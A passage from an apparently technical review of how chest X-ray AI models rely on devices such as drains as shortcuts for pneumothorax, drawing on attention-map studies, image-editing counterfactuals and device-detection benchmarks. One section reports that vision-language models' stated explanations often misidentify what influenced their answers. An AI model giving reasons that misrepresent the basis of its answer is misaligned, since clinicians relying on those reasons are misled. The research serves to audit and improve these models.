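The negative correlations are small, so the relationship between attention and the effect of covering patches was closer to none than to an inverse one. LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the film 99.1% of the time, so covering patches had very little effect for its attention to correlate with. For MedGemma, attention rollout and integrated gradients did no better than raw attention.

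Covering the boxed disease affected MedGemma's answers more than its attention map would suggest. Qwen3-VL, by contrast, put a fifth of its attention inside the boxes, but they accounted for only 3% of the effect on its answers. Its map could therefore look reassuring even when the answer depended mostly on something else.

The paper gives no such correlation for the classifiers, so it is unclear how high an accurate map would score. The correlation also wasn't negative in a second collection, VinDr-CXR, where the three versions of MedGemma had correlations of 0.05 to 0.06 on 300 questions each. Attention still didn't usefully track the effect of covering. On these films, the share of attention inside the true box exceeded the shuffled control in only 27–33% of cases.

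A bad map doesn't mean the model ignores the disease. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested CheXagent, a chest X-ray VLM whose attention weights they could not extract. On VinDr-CXR, covering the radiologist's box affected its answer much more than covering a random area of the same size. PadChest showed no clear difference.

The third test, like any method that covers one patch at a time, may leave half of a small pneumothorax or most of a drain visible. A grey patch can also look like disease, but other fills didn't produce a positive correlation either, so the choice of grey probably doesn't explain the result.

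### Checking maps against edited films

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, found a way to distinguish errors in the maps from errors in the models. They first looked for questions where they could confirm which region the vision language model had used. For each question, they used RadEdit, an image-editing model, to repaint the region experts had marked and remove the finding. They kept the question only if the vision language model had answered it correctly, changed its answer after this edit, and kept its answer after an edit to the rest of the film.

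Only 2.3% of questions passed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 4.9% for Lingshu, a related model trained on medical data. Many failed because the model answered wrongly. Others failed even though the model answered correctly, because the marked region was not shown to be responsible for the answer.

The team tested 11 existing methods across six VLMs on the questions that passed. The table shows the average overlap with the experts' boxes for some of these methods and for the team's own, MedFocus.

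| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Attention from individual heads | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

The boxes from gradient-weighted attention contained nearly all of the expert box every time, so they must have covered most of the film. A box drawn around the entire image would probably score about the same. None of the other ten existing methods beat gradient-weighted attention on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR. Tuning the brightness cut-off for three of the methods, including occlusion, raised their average overlap to about 25–26%, still well below the 37.9% for MedFocus.

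MedFocus divides the X-ray into named regions, such as the left lung and the heart, and blacks them out one at a time or in groups. It then reports the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. Its lead on ImaGenome may be partly due to its regions, which Xiong and colleagues took from that dataset.

MedFocus would be of limited use for detecting when a model uses a drain as a shortcut. All its regions are parts of the body, so if a model relied on a drain in the right lung, MedFocus could at best identify "right lung". The benchmark has a similar gap because it keeps only questions where the marked region decided the answer, which leaves out models that were right because of a device elsewhere on the film. If a drain lies inside the marked region, RadEdit might remove it along with the air, and the changed answer would not show which one had mattered.

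### Similar attention, different answers

Even an accurate attention map leaves out half of the calculation. For each image token *j*, the model has a weight *M*<sub>j</sub> and a list of numbers called a value, *V*<sub>j</sub>, which holds the information it takes from that token. The image's contribution to the result is

Σ<sub>j</sub> *M*<sub>j</sub> *V*<sub>j</sub>,

but an attention map shows only the weights.

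Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Maps*, used liver CT, brain MRI and breast MRI to compare scans of the same patient with and without contrast agent, a substance that makes some lesions easier to see. They picked cases that a model got wrong without contrast and right with it. The attention maps for the two scans were very similar.

They then copied either the weights or the values from one run of the model into the other. On the liver scans without contrast, copying the weights raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 22 percentage points, and copying the values raised it by 38. For MedGemma, the gains were 35 and 58 points. Accuracy could only rise because the team had selected cases with wrong answers, and some of the gain may come from disturbing the model. But copying the values also had the larger effect in the reverse test, where copying from the scan without contrast made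 correct answers wrong.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test chest films, and the attention weights clearly mattered too. But their result shows how a model could attend strongly to the top of the lung and still miss a pneumothorax there, because the values from those tokens carried too little information about the thin pleural line.

### What a bright drain is worth as evidence

A hot spot on a drain doesn't prove that a model relies on the drain, because the mapping method may favour sharp edges or produce maps that look the same whichever finding the model is asked about. A hot spot on the lung doesn't rule out reliance on the drain either, since the map may be too coarse to separate the two or may miss the drain altogether.

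Suppose that when a classifier relies on drains, the brightest point of its map lands on the drain in 36% of films, the rate Saporta and colleagues found for devices. For a classifier that ignores drains, suppose the rate is 10%, an invented figure. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of reliance from 50% to 78% after seeing one map that peaks on the drain, but lower it only to 42% after seeing one that peaks elsewhere.

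Maps are more informative when many are examined together. Over 100 randomly chosen films, the maps would peak on the drain about 36 times for the first classifier and 10 times for the second, a difference that would be easy to see. Researchers would first have to measure the lower figure on a network known to ignore drains, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with the hospital tag.

The best argument for saliency maps is that they suggest what to test next. *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) gives the example that a map might reveal that a chest tube or skin fold had triggered a false report of pneumothorax. Even a map that is often wrong can be useful in this way if someone checks the suspicion by changing the image. The COVID-19 researchers checked what their maps suggested by swapping the lettering between films.

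## Experiments that remove the device or the disease

Editing a single film avoids the main weakness of subgroup comparisons, which is that patients with drains also differ from other patients in other ways. If researchers erase only the drain and the pneumothorax score falls, the drain must have contributed to the score. However, it is hard to make sure that the edit changed nothing else.

### What each edit can show

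Suppose a model correctly reports a pneumothorax on a film that also shows a drain. Researchers can remove either the drain or the pneumothorax and keep the other.

| After removing only the drain | After removing only the air | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still reports pneumothorax | Stops reporting it | The model uses the air and doesn't need the drain |
| Stops reporting it | Still reports pneumothorax | The model relies on the drain |
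| Stops reporting it | Stops reporting it | The model needs both cues |
| Still reports pneumothorax | Still reports pneumothorax | Either cue is enough, or the model uses neither |

Removing both the drain and the pneumothorax would settle the last case. If the model still reported a pneumothorax, it would be using something else in the film or ignoring the film. Researchers can also add a drain to a film without one to test for false alarms. In all these tests, scores are more informative than yes-or-no answers, because an edit can lower a score a lot without pushing it below the threshold.

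### Erasing the air and keeping the drain

The usual editing tool is a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing random noise step by step, often guided by a text prompt. To edit a film, the software adds noise to it and then removes the noise using a new prompt, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a standard phrase for a normal chest. But these generators are also trained on hospital films, so they learn the same link between drains and pneumothorax as the classifiers do. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows an example in which LANCE, an editing method guided only by a prompt, erased the drain along with the pneumothorax. Another method, DiffEdit, automatically selects the area to change, and that area often included the drain.

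RadEdit prevents this with two masks. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt (*ε*<sub>text</sub>) and once without it (*ε*<sub>none</sub>). Inside the "edit" mask, which covers the air, RadEdit greatly exaggerates the difference between the two:

*ε* = *ε*<sub>none</sub> + 15 × (*ε*<sub>text</sub> − *ε*<sub>none</sub>)

It uses *ε*<sub>none</sub> alone outside that mask, so the surroundings can adjust slightly and no hard border appears. After every step, it restores the original inside the "keep" mask, which covers the drain.

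Pérez-García and colleagues used this method on CANDID-PTX, a collection in which only 1% of films show a drain without a pneumothorax. The real test set had 16 such films, and editing produced 628 more. They then tested two classifiers, one trained on CANDID-PTX and the other on SIIM-ACR, where it was also trained to outline pneumothoraces and drains.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real test films | Accuracy after erasing the air and keeping the drain |
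|---|---|---|
| Trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on SIIM-ACR, with outlines | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The CANDID-PTX classifier flagged a pneumothorax on 82% of the edited films, although none of them should show one. Some of the edits may have left air behind, but the other classifier flagged only 18% of the same films, so leftover air detectable by a good classifier can't explain most of the false alarms.

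The two accuracies for each classifier are not quite comparable, because the real test set contains films with and without a pneumothorax, while the edited set contains only films without one. The experiment also doesn't prove that the drain caused the false alarms, since other lines and the patient's position remained in the picture. Also erasing the drain would have tested that. The experiment doesn't show why the second classifier did better either, because it differed from the first in both its training films and its training task.

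In a similar test on COVID-19, Pérez-García and colleagues erased the signs of disease from films but kept the lettering and other hospital marks. A classifier whose positive and negative training films came from different sources fell from 99.1% accuracy on the real films to 5.5% on the edited ones. A classifier trained on films from a single source scored 74.4% on the real films and 76.0% on the edited ones, which gives some reassurance about the quality of the edits.

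The team also used RadEdit to add pacemakers to healthy films. A lung-tracing network outlined the lungs less accurately on the edited films, and its overlap score fell from 97.4 to 85.0 out of 100. In the published example, the network traced around the pacemaker as if it were the edge of the lung. A device can therefore disrupt a model's output even when the model isn't using it to predict disease.

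### Adding and removing the drain

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), Weng, Pegios and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove drains from ChestX-ray14 films that had them and add drains to films that didn't. They did the same with pacemakers in CheXpert. A separate classifier that detects the device guides the diffusion model until the device disappears or appears. The software also compares the half-finished edit with the original and limits changes to the areas that differ most, so nobody has to draw a mask.

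The team tested whether such edits can measure a classifier's reliance on a device. They built training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased patients had the device, trained a classifier on each set, and recorded how its disease score changed after the edits. The table also shows the AUC on test films with the same mix as the training set and on a balanced test set, in which the device is uncorrelated with the disease.

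| Finding and device | Diseased training films with device | AUC, same mix | AUC, balanced | Change in score: device removed | Change in score: device added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
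| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Editing a drain into a film raised the pneumothorax score more when the training data linked drains and pneumothorax more closely. All three classifiers were given the same edited films, and scores barely changed on average for classifiers trained on balanced data, so a general side effect of editing is unlikely to explain the result. This is the most direct evidence that a classifier can respond to the drain itself and not just to something that accompanies it.

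Removing a drain had surprisingly little effect, even on the classifier trained with a drain in every diseased film. This may be partly because the edits were incomplete. They changed the device detector's confidence by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains, which suggests that many drains were still partly visible. Because a drain crosses ribs and lung, it is probably harder to erase completely than a compact pacemaker. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that the classifier did not depend on the drain.

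For the classifier trained on data balanced for pacemakers, the edits moved a film's score up or down by an average of 0.12, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. A change of that size on a single film could therefore be noise.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator might change the disease along with the device. To reduce this risk, they trained the device detector only on diseased patients, so it could not use disease to predict the device. They checked the generated images with automatic measures of realism and similarity, which might miss a slight change in a pleural line. The training sets were artificial, so the results show that the method can detect reliance on a device, but not how strongly published models rely on one.

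### Adding disease to normal films

RoentMod edits disease but not devices. It combines a chest X-ray generator with a general image-editing method to add a finding that the user describes in words. Cooke and colleagues used it to add six findings, one at a time, to X-rays whose reports mentioned nothing abnormal. The findings were an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema), fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, a hernia and a lung mass, and did not include pneumothorax.

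A radiologist and a trainee each examined 400 edited films and judged 93% of the 800 realistic. They saw no real films, so it is unclear how many of those they would have rejected. The six findings appeared in 89–99% of the films where the prompt asked for them. Two others, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70%, and the team dropped them. Nodules are among the subtle findings that models are prone to miss, so tests with generated disease may leave out the cases of most interest.

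Adding one finding raised the scores for other findings in all four models the team tested. In ELIXR-B, a large pretrained model, the scores for pneumonia and pulmonary oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the team added a different finding. Ark+, another pretrained model, responded less overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points.

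Some of those increases may have been correct. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the films generated from prompts for a different finding, and in 92% of those with added oedema. The generator had evidently learned which diseases occur together, just as LANCE had learned that drains accompany pneumothorax. The increases are still good evidence that these models have trouble distinguishing diseases. They don't show how the models respond to tubes, but a model that raises every score when a patient looks ill could plausibly do the same when a tube is present.

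### Swapping films and covering findings

To test models that answer questions or write reports, researchers have mostly changed the disease or the whole film, not the device. If a model still reports a finding after researchers remove the evidence for it, its answer is poorly grounded in the image. A device could be the cause, but so could the wording of the question, another disease or a general tendency to say "yes".

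Lotfinia and colleagues asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR films. Five took images and text, two took only text, and one was a classifier built on RAD-DINO, a pretrained image encoder. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3%, ahead of two of the five image-and-text systems. The best of those five, Gemma-4-26B, scored 68.8%. They had reported a gap of only 5.7 points in an earlier version of the audit, which covered nine systems.

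The main test replaced each film with another patient's. One replacement had the same label for the finding in question, and the other had the opposite label. Researchers can then calculate

premium = (answers changed by the opposite label) − (answers changed by the same label),

where both terms are percentages of the answers that were originally correct. A model that ignores the film has a premium of 0. Mistral-Small-4 changed its answers about equally often after either swap, so its premium was close to 0 as well. Three of the models that took images and text had premiums of 23 to 31 points, and the RAD-DINO classifier had 42.

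However, the swap shows only whether the film affects the answer, not which part of the film does, so a model could do well on this test by looking only at drains. The premium equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measured on the replacement films. With drains as common as in the Munich test set, a program that detected only drains would have a premium of 62 points on pneumothorax questions. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement films were matched only on the label, so an answer could depend on the devices that accompany a disease.

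For 452 questions, the team also blacked out the box a radiologist had drawn around the finding. As a control, they blacked out an equal area elsewhere, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest. The table shows how many originally correct answers changed.

| Model | Finding covered | Control area covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
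| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The RAD-DINO classifier responded more than any other model to a change of film, but less than any except LLaVA-Med to covering the finding. It clearly uses the film, so it must get much of its information from outside the boxes that cover the finding. That information could include devices or parts of the disease that the boxes left out.

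Radiologists' answers to the same kind of test show that the boxes often missed part of the finding. On 100 films with a finding, one radiologist changed 38.4% of the originally correct answers after the box was covered, and another changed 13.3%. The three models with the highest rates in the table changed 20.5–27.7% on these films. One of the radiologists judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes covered the main location of the finding. On those 50 films, the radiologists changed 62.2% and 24.4% of their correct answers. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the disease, since a careful reader may still see enough of it around the patch.

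These results provide little evidence about small pneumothoraces. Only 37 of the 452 boxes marked a pneumothorax, and the team used only boxes of at least 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the 224-by-224 image. A box around a thin rim of air is larger than the rim, but the size limit would still exclude many of the smallest cases.

### Hiding evidence from report generators

Unlike a model answering a yes-or-no question about a finding, a report generator has to mention the finding unprompted. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) tested eight report-writing VLMs on MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR films with a labelled box around each finding. It looked for two kinds of failure. In a "direct shortcut", the report still mentions a finding after the researchers cover it. In a "contextual shortcut", the report is less likely to mention a visible finding after they cover other diseases on the film.

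Both failures varied widely between models and between the two collections. The models whose reports scored best on the usual measures were not always the ones whose statements depended most on the right part of the film, so a high report score is a poor guide to grounding.

The contextual test is more like covering a drain. If a model stopped reporting a visible pneumothorax once the drain was covered, it had probably been using the drain. But Ruffini and colleagues define contextual shortcuts in terms of neighbouring diseases, so their finding concerns diseases that occur together. In either version, the patch itself could cause the change. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, covering a control area changed 15% of MedGemma's correct answers.

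Another experiment removed detail from the whole image. In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout built their own version of LLaVA-Rad, a report generator whose encoder divides the X-ray into 1,369 image tokens. When they averaged all the tokens into one before the language model, report quality stayed about the same. Averaging 14 randomly chosen tokens, about 1%, worked nearly as well. Removing the tokens for particular regions lowered scores modestly, mostly on measures of clinical content.

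The reports therefore depended mainly on a general impression of the film. The encoder mixes information between regions before anyone removes a token, so the model may have had access to more than 1% of the picture. Scores for whole reports can also hide the loss of a finding as rare as pneumothorax.

### Erasing lesions from the image

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used a tool called LaMa to fill in each lesion with plausible tissue, a less obvious change than a black rectangle. They tested nine commercial VLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on chest films, colonoscopy pictures, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. For each of the 219 images with a lesion, they also made a control version in which LaMa filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone.

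The models answered correctly on 83–89% of the images with the lesion present. After the researchers erased the lesion, the models still reported it on 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the images. No model reported a lesion when the researchers replaced the picture with a plain grey one, so something in the edited image, and not the question alone, led to these answers. Gurram and colleagues list the surrounding tissue, an instrument, leftover traces of the lesion and the edit itself as possibilities.

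Their main measure subtracts the effect of editing:

gap = (share of erased images on which the model does not report the lesion) − (the same share for control images)

A model has a gap of 0 if it always gives the same answer or if it answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit. The nine models had gaps of 0.27 to 0.47. On a smaller set of only chest films, including 36 with a lesion, the three models tested had gaps between 0 and 0.08, so erasing the lesion changed their answers barely more than editing elsewhere did. This result is poor, but it comes from few films and isn't specific to pneumothorax.

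Two specialists, who did not know which images had been edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 LaMa erasures. The nine models reported the finding 43% of the time (confidence interval 32% to 56%) on the 20 images that the specialists accepted as free of it. The problem therefore occurs even on convincing edits, although these results are interim and more radiologists are still reading the images.

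The experiment removes disease but never devices. If a model still reports a pneumothorax after someone erases the air from a film that shows a drain, only a further edit that removes the drain can show whether the drain caused the model's report.

### Asking the model for its reasons

In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs can be trusted to explain their answers about chest films, which would be a simpler way to learn why a model reported a pneumothorax. They changed the text or the image in the questions and compared the explanations that six VLMs gave. Changing the text altered the explanations more than changing the image did, and a model could answer accurately while explaining its answer badly.

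Commercial models averaged 25.0% and open models 1.4% on a score for how well their explanations identified what had influenced their answers. The automatic scoring agreed with radiologists about as well as the radiologists agreed with one another. Even when an explanation mentioned a planted cue, the reasoning was not necessarily based on the image. A model might therefore cite a pleural line when its answer was based on the drain, so its stated reasons can't replace testing it on edited images.

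### Side effects of the edits

As with occlusion maps, a patch can change an answer by itself, and the measured size of this effect depends on where the control patch is placed. When Lotfinia and colleagues put the control patch in a far corner, MedGemma changed 5.6% of its correct answers. When they put it in a matching position, usually over the other side of the chest, the model changed 15.3%. The second control is fairer because it covers similar anatomy, but it can hide real evidence if the disease affects both lungs.

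Generated edits look more natural, but they can change the anatomy. Pérez-García and colleagues added oedema to healthy films and measured how well a lung-tracing network's outlines matched the original lungs. The overlap was 95.5 on the original films, 93.9 after RadEdit and 78.9 after LANCE, which had moved the lung borders. Moving the borders would be a serious fault when studying pneumothorax, because readers look for the edge of the lung to detect it.

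Masks protect the parts of the image they cover, but they work poorly where the drain and the trapped air overlap. If the tip of a drain lies in the air, a mask that preserves the drain may also preserve a little of the air around it, while a rectangle over the air may hide the tip. Both edits change one cue by the wrong amount, which makes a small change in the model's score hard to interpret.

Models may also detect edits that people overlook. Gurram and colleagues trained a detector that separated control edits from untouched images with an AUC of 0.83, while their radiologist separated edited from unedited images with an AUC of 0.64. They also pasted the original lesion back into erased images, which restored the lesion but left traces of editing around it. A model they had trained on edited images reported the lesion as absent in 7% of these images, compared with 87% after full erasure.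 That model's output therefore depended far more on whether the lesion was missing than on the traces of editing.

### Training on edited images

Edited films can also serve as training data. Cooke and colleagues trained a classifier on real ChestX-ray14 films together with RoentMod versions of them. Its AUC was 3–19% higher in internal tests than that of an existing classifier trained only on real films from that collection, and 1–11% higher in external tests for five of the six findings. The two classifiers used different splits of the data, so the edited films may not explain the whole difference. Models trained on much larger collections still did better on films from other hospitals.

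The new classifier responded less to unrelated findings. But each edited film had only one added disease, and the classifier began to underestimate other diseases whenever one was present. Training on films with drains but no pneumothorax could similarly teach a model that a drain rules out a pneumothorax.

Gurram and colleagues trained MedScope-4B, a small VLM, on erased and control images. It reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present, far fewer than the commercial models did, and was about as accurate as they were when the lesion was there. But this improvement did not carry over to unedited images. On 103 pairs of colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, MedScope-4B did no better than the model it was built from.

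MedScope-4B did worse still on chest films, answering "absent" for all 100 films with a pneumothorax in a set of new SIIM-ACR patients. Its first stage of training had included only four images of a pneumothorax, and 80% of the chest X-ray training examples about pneumothorax had the answer "absent". After the team added films from 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without, the retrained model found 53 of the 100 and raised false alarms on 5 of 100 films without one.

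## What generated reports mention and omit

Report generators often mention a larger share of the devices on films than of the pneumothoraces, nodules or fractures. This is partly because some models mention devices on almost any film, including films that have none. General-purpose models also miss many tubes, even when asked only to find tubes.

### Devices and diseases on the same films

*CheXbert*, a program that assigns the 14 CheXpert labels to a report based on its wording, lets researchers score generated reports finding by finding. *CheXPoT* (2026), a paper on correcting generated reports, gives these scores for the reports MedGemma-4B generated from 4,145 films. Precision is the share of a model's mentions that are correct. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

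| Finding | Films with it | Named when present (recall) | Precision | Named when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 630 | 86.7% | 19.1% | about 66% |
| Pneumothorax | 101 | 31.7% | 8.5% | about 9% |
| Lung lesion | 50 | 2.0% | 2.9% | about 1% |
| Fracture | 56 | 0% | 0% | unknown |

MedGemma's reports had high recall for devices but named only one of the 50 lung lesions, a label that covers nodules and masses, and none of the 56 fractures. Much of the high recall for devices reflects how readily the model writes about them, since its reports also mentioned devices on about two-thirds of the films without one. Recall exceeded the rate of false mentions by 21 percentage points for devices and 23 for pneumothorax, so the reports separated films with and without the finding about equally badly in both cases.

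The correction system in *CheXPoT* edits each draft report after checking it against the image. It removed many false mentions of pneumothorax, but also about half of the correct ones. It removed only about a ninth of the correct mentions of devices.

*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports a similar ranking for a different model on the CheXpert test set. The model's F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, out of 100) were 93 for support devices, 57.1 for pneumothorax, 47.1 for lung lesions and 20 for fractures.

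However, a high F1 score is easier to get on common findings. If devices and pneumothorax were as common as in CheXpert's training data, a program that reported both on every film would score 72 for devices and 17 for pneumothorax. The model also did well on at least one common disease label, scoring 88.1 for lung opacity, a broad label for any abnormal whiteness in the lung.

### Devices that the reference leaves out

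Some of MedGemma's mentions counted as false may refer to real devices. Radiologists don't list every wire, and two people looking at the same film can disagree about what counts as a device. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sources of labels for the same 735 MIMIC-CXR studies. One person marked support devices on 23.9% of the images and another on 49.1%. The "Findings" sections of the reports mentioned devices in 32.0% of studies and the summaries in 18.0%.

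If the second person was right and a generator named a device on exactly those 361 studies, its precision could be no higher than 65% when scored against the 235 "Findings" sections that mention one. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) shows the problem on a single film. The radiologist had mentioned the devices only collectively, so three devices that the model listed counted as errors, although a second model described the same three.

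Other generators leave devices out. Reviewers of 100 reports in *TransXplainRRG* (2026) put 35% in a "long-term risk" category when they counted devices and 30% when they did not. In one published example, the model named three of four devices but missed the fourth and a partly collapsed lung. In another, it missed one device but described a pacemaker that the radiologist's report had omitted.

In an intensive care example from *AR-RRG* (2026), the patient had a breathing tube, a stomach tube and a catheter in a neck vein. The baseline generator mentioned none of them and described widespread disease that wasn't there. The full system did mention devices, but it inferred them from the reports of similar patients. A report can therefore name the right tube even if the model hasn't detected it on the film. The developers chose these single films, so the examples show that such failures occur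 but not how often.

### MAIRA-X on lines and tubes

The second version of the MAIRA-X paper, *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), gives the most detailed scores for devices. MAIRA-X's developers prompted the model to describe lines and tubes, and they chose its training settings partly by its scores on them.

GPT-4o turned each report into a list of devices, with the type, side, tip position and any change since the previous film. A program then scored the generated reports by comparing their lists with those from the original reports. On 40,000 test studies, MAIRA-X averaged an F1 of 80.3 across nine types of device, compared with 62.4 for the earlier MAIRA-2. MAIRA-X gave the right number of devices in 94.2% of studies that had none and 62.8% of those with three or more.

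The model was much weaker on misplaced devices, with an F1 of 41.3. Only 8.4% of the devices in the dataset were misplaced, and the score was low even though the developers included each study with a misplaced device twice in training. Naming a catheter is easier than noticing that its tip is in the wrong vein, but the misplacement is often more useful to report.

The paper gives no separate scores for pneumothorax, nodules or fractures. The average F1 over all 14 CheXpert labels was 51.1, but it can't be fairly compared with the 80.3 because it includes devices and several rare findings. MAIRA-X could also copy mentions of some devices from the patient's previous report.

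Nine radiologists reviewed generated and original reports on 600 studies without knowing which were which. They found at least one sentence missing from 12.7% of the generated reports and 8.0% of the originals. Disease accounted for 67.2% of the errors in generated reports and 58.5% in originals, while lines and tubes accounted for 31.1% and 38.3%. Generated reports averaged 0.29 errors each and originals 0.22, which implies that the generated reports had about 50% more errors about disease but only slightly more about lines and tubes.

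That fits with the model being closer to radiologists on hardware than on disease, but another measure suggests a larger gap on hardware. For the 300 studies chosen for their lines and tubes, Sharma and colleagues also compared each report with the reviewers' corrected version. The original reports scored 98.1 for device type, and the generated reports scored 88.0. The reviewers often disagreed, though. More than 80% of the sentences flagged for errors or omissions were flagged by only one of the three reviewers.

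The ten most common types of error include atelectasis, fluid around the lung and the position of breathing tubes, but not pneumothorax. Pneumothorax may have been too rare in the 600 studies to make the list, even if the model often missed it.

### General-purpose models looking for tubes

Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, asked three commercial models which of four devices each film showed and whether each device was correctly placed. The 4,813 films came from RANZCR CLiP, a public collection in which nearly every patient has a central line. One of the four devices, the Swan–Ganz catheter, is a thin line that runs through the heart into the artery of the lung. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

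| Device | Films with it | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endotracheal tube | 1,276 | 53.4% / 82.2% | 91.2% / 88.7% | 58.3% / 91.2% |
| Nasogastric tube | 1,251 | 39.5% / 81.6% | 44.1% / 82.8% | 56.8% / 85.5% |
| Central line | 4,707 | 63.1% / 17.0% | 85.0% / 8.5% | 46.9% / 28.3% |
| Swan–Ganz catheter | 120 | 24.2% / 89.5% | 8.3% / 99.2% | 1.7% / 98.9% |

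Only Gemini's result for the endotracheal tube comes close to what a hospital would expect. All three models reported a central line more often on films without one than on films with one. Just 106 films had no central line, and 103 of those showed another listed device, so the models may have mistaken another tube for a central line.

The models were even worse at judging position. Gemini flagged 29.1% of the misplaced central lines but also about 24% of the correctly placed ones. Claude flagged 2.0% of the misplaced lines, even though its instructions were to answer "abnormal" when in doubt. On a subset of 377 films, two radiologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.97 for the presence of an endotracheal tube, compared with 0.84 for Gemini. The radiologists viewed the same compressed images as the models, on laptop screens and without zooming in.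 Both were study authors, but neither could see the models' answers or the correct ones.

These results suggest that general-purpose models don't reliably notice devices. They don't show whether the same models are better at detecting devices than disease, because Güzel and colleagues didn't ask about disease. Rewording the prompt could double or triple a model's sensitivity.

### A model that found no pneumothoraces

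Kale and Bajwa asked models whether a film showed evidence of one finding at a time, so a model could not detect a finding but leave it out in favor of another. They took 6,048 questions from ChestX-ray14, balanced by sex, age, finding and correct answer. The model had to begin each answer with "Yes" or "No" and then explain briefly. The table gives the sensitivity of four open models on 432 positive films per finding.

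| Finding | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Enlarged heart | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Fluid around the lung | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| Mass | 46.1% | 61.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Nodule | 43.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0% | 0% |

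A fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to 98.6% of the questions. MedGemma did worst on pneumothorax, nodules and masses, as one might expect if small findings are the hardest to detect. Lingshu didn't show this pattern, and Qwen2.5-VL missed every case of fluid around the lung, which is often easy to see. High sensitivity can also be misleading, since MedGemma found nearly every case of atelectasis but also reported it on 68% of the films without it.

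Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but Lingshu found two-thirds of the pneumothoraces and HuatuoGPT-Vision found none. Medical training can evidently fix the problem in this type of network, but it doesn't always.

### Prompt, resolution and size

To test several possible explanations for the zeros, Kale and Bajwa then tried four prompts: the original, a bare question, one that allowed only a one-word answer, and one that told the model to act as a clinician. Across all four, Qwen2.5-VL never answered "yes" in 1,728 attempts on films that showed a pneumothorax. The one-word prompt raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's sensitivity to 79.2% for nodules and 69.4% for fluid, but only to 6.2% for pneumothorax. Its false alarms for nodules and fluid rose by about as much, so the prompt made the model more likely to answer "yes" but no better at distinguishing films with these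 findings from films without them.

The main test used images shrunk to 512 by 512 pixels, which might have erased thin pleural lines. At the full 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Qwen2.5-VL still missed all 100 pneumothoraces tested, though it could answer "yes" to other questions about the same films, such as whether they were chest X-rays. Both failing models also missed all 210 cases in which pneumothorax was the only label, so other diseases on the film weren't the cause.

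A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times as large, with 72 billion parameters, found 19 of the 432 pneumothoraces. MedGemma improved more with size, from 37.7% with 4 billion parameters to 56.5% with 27 billion.

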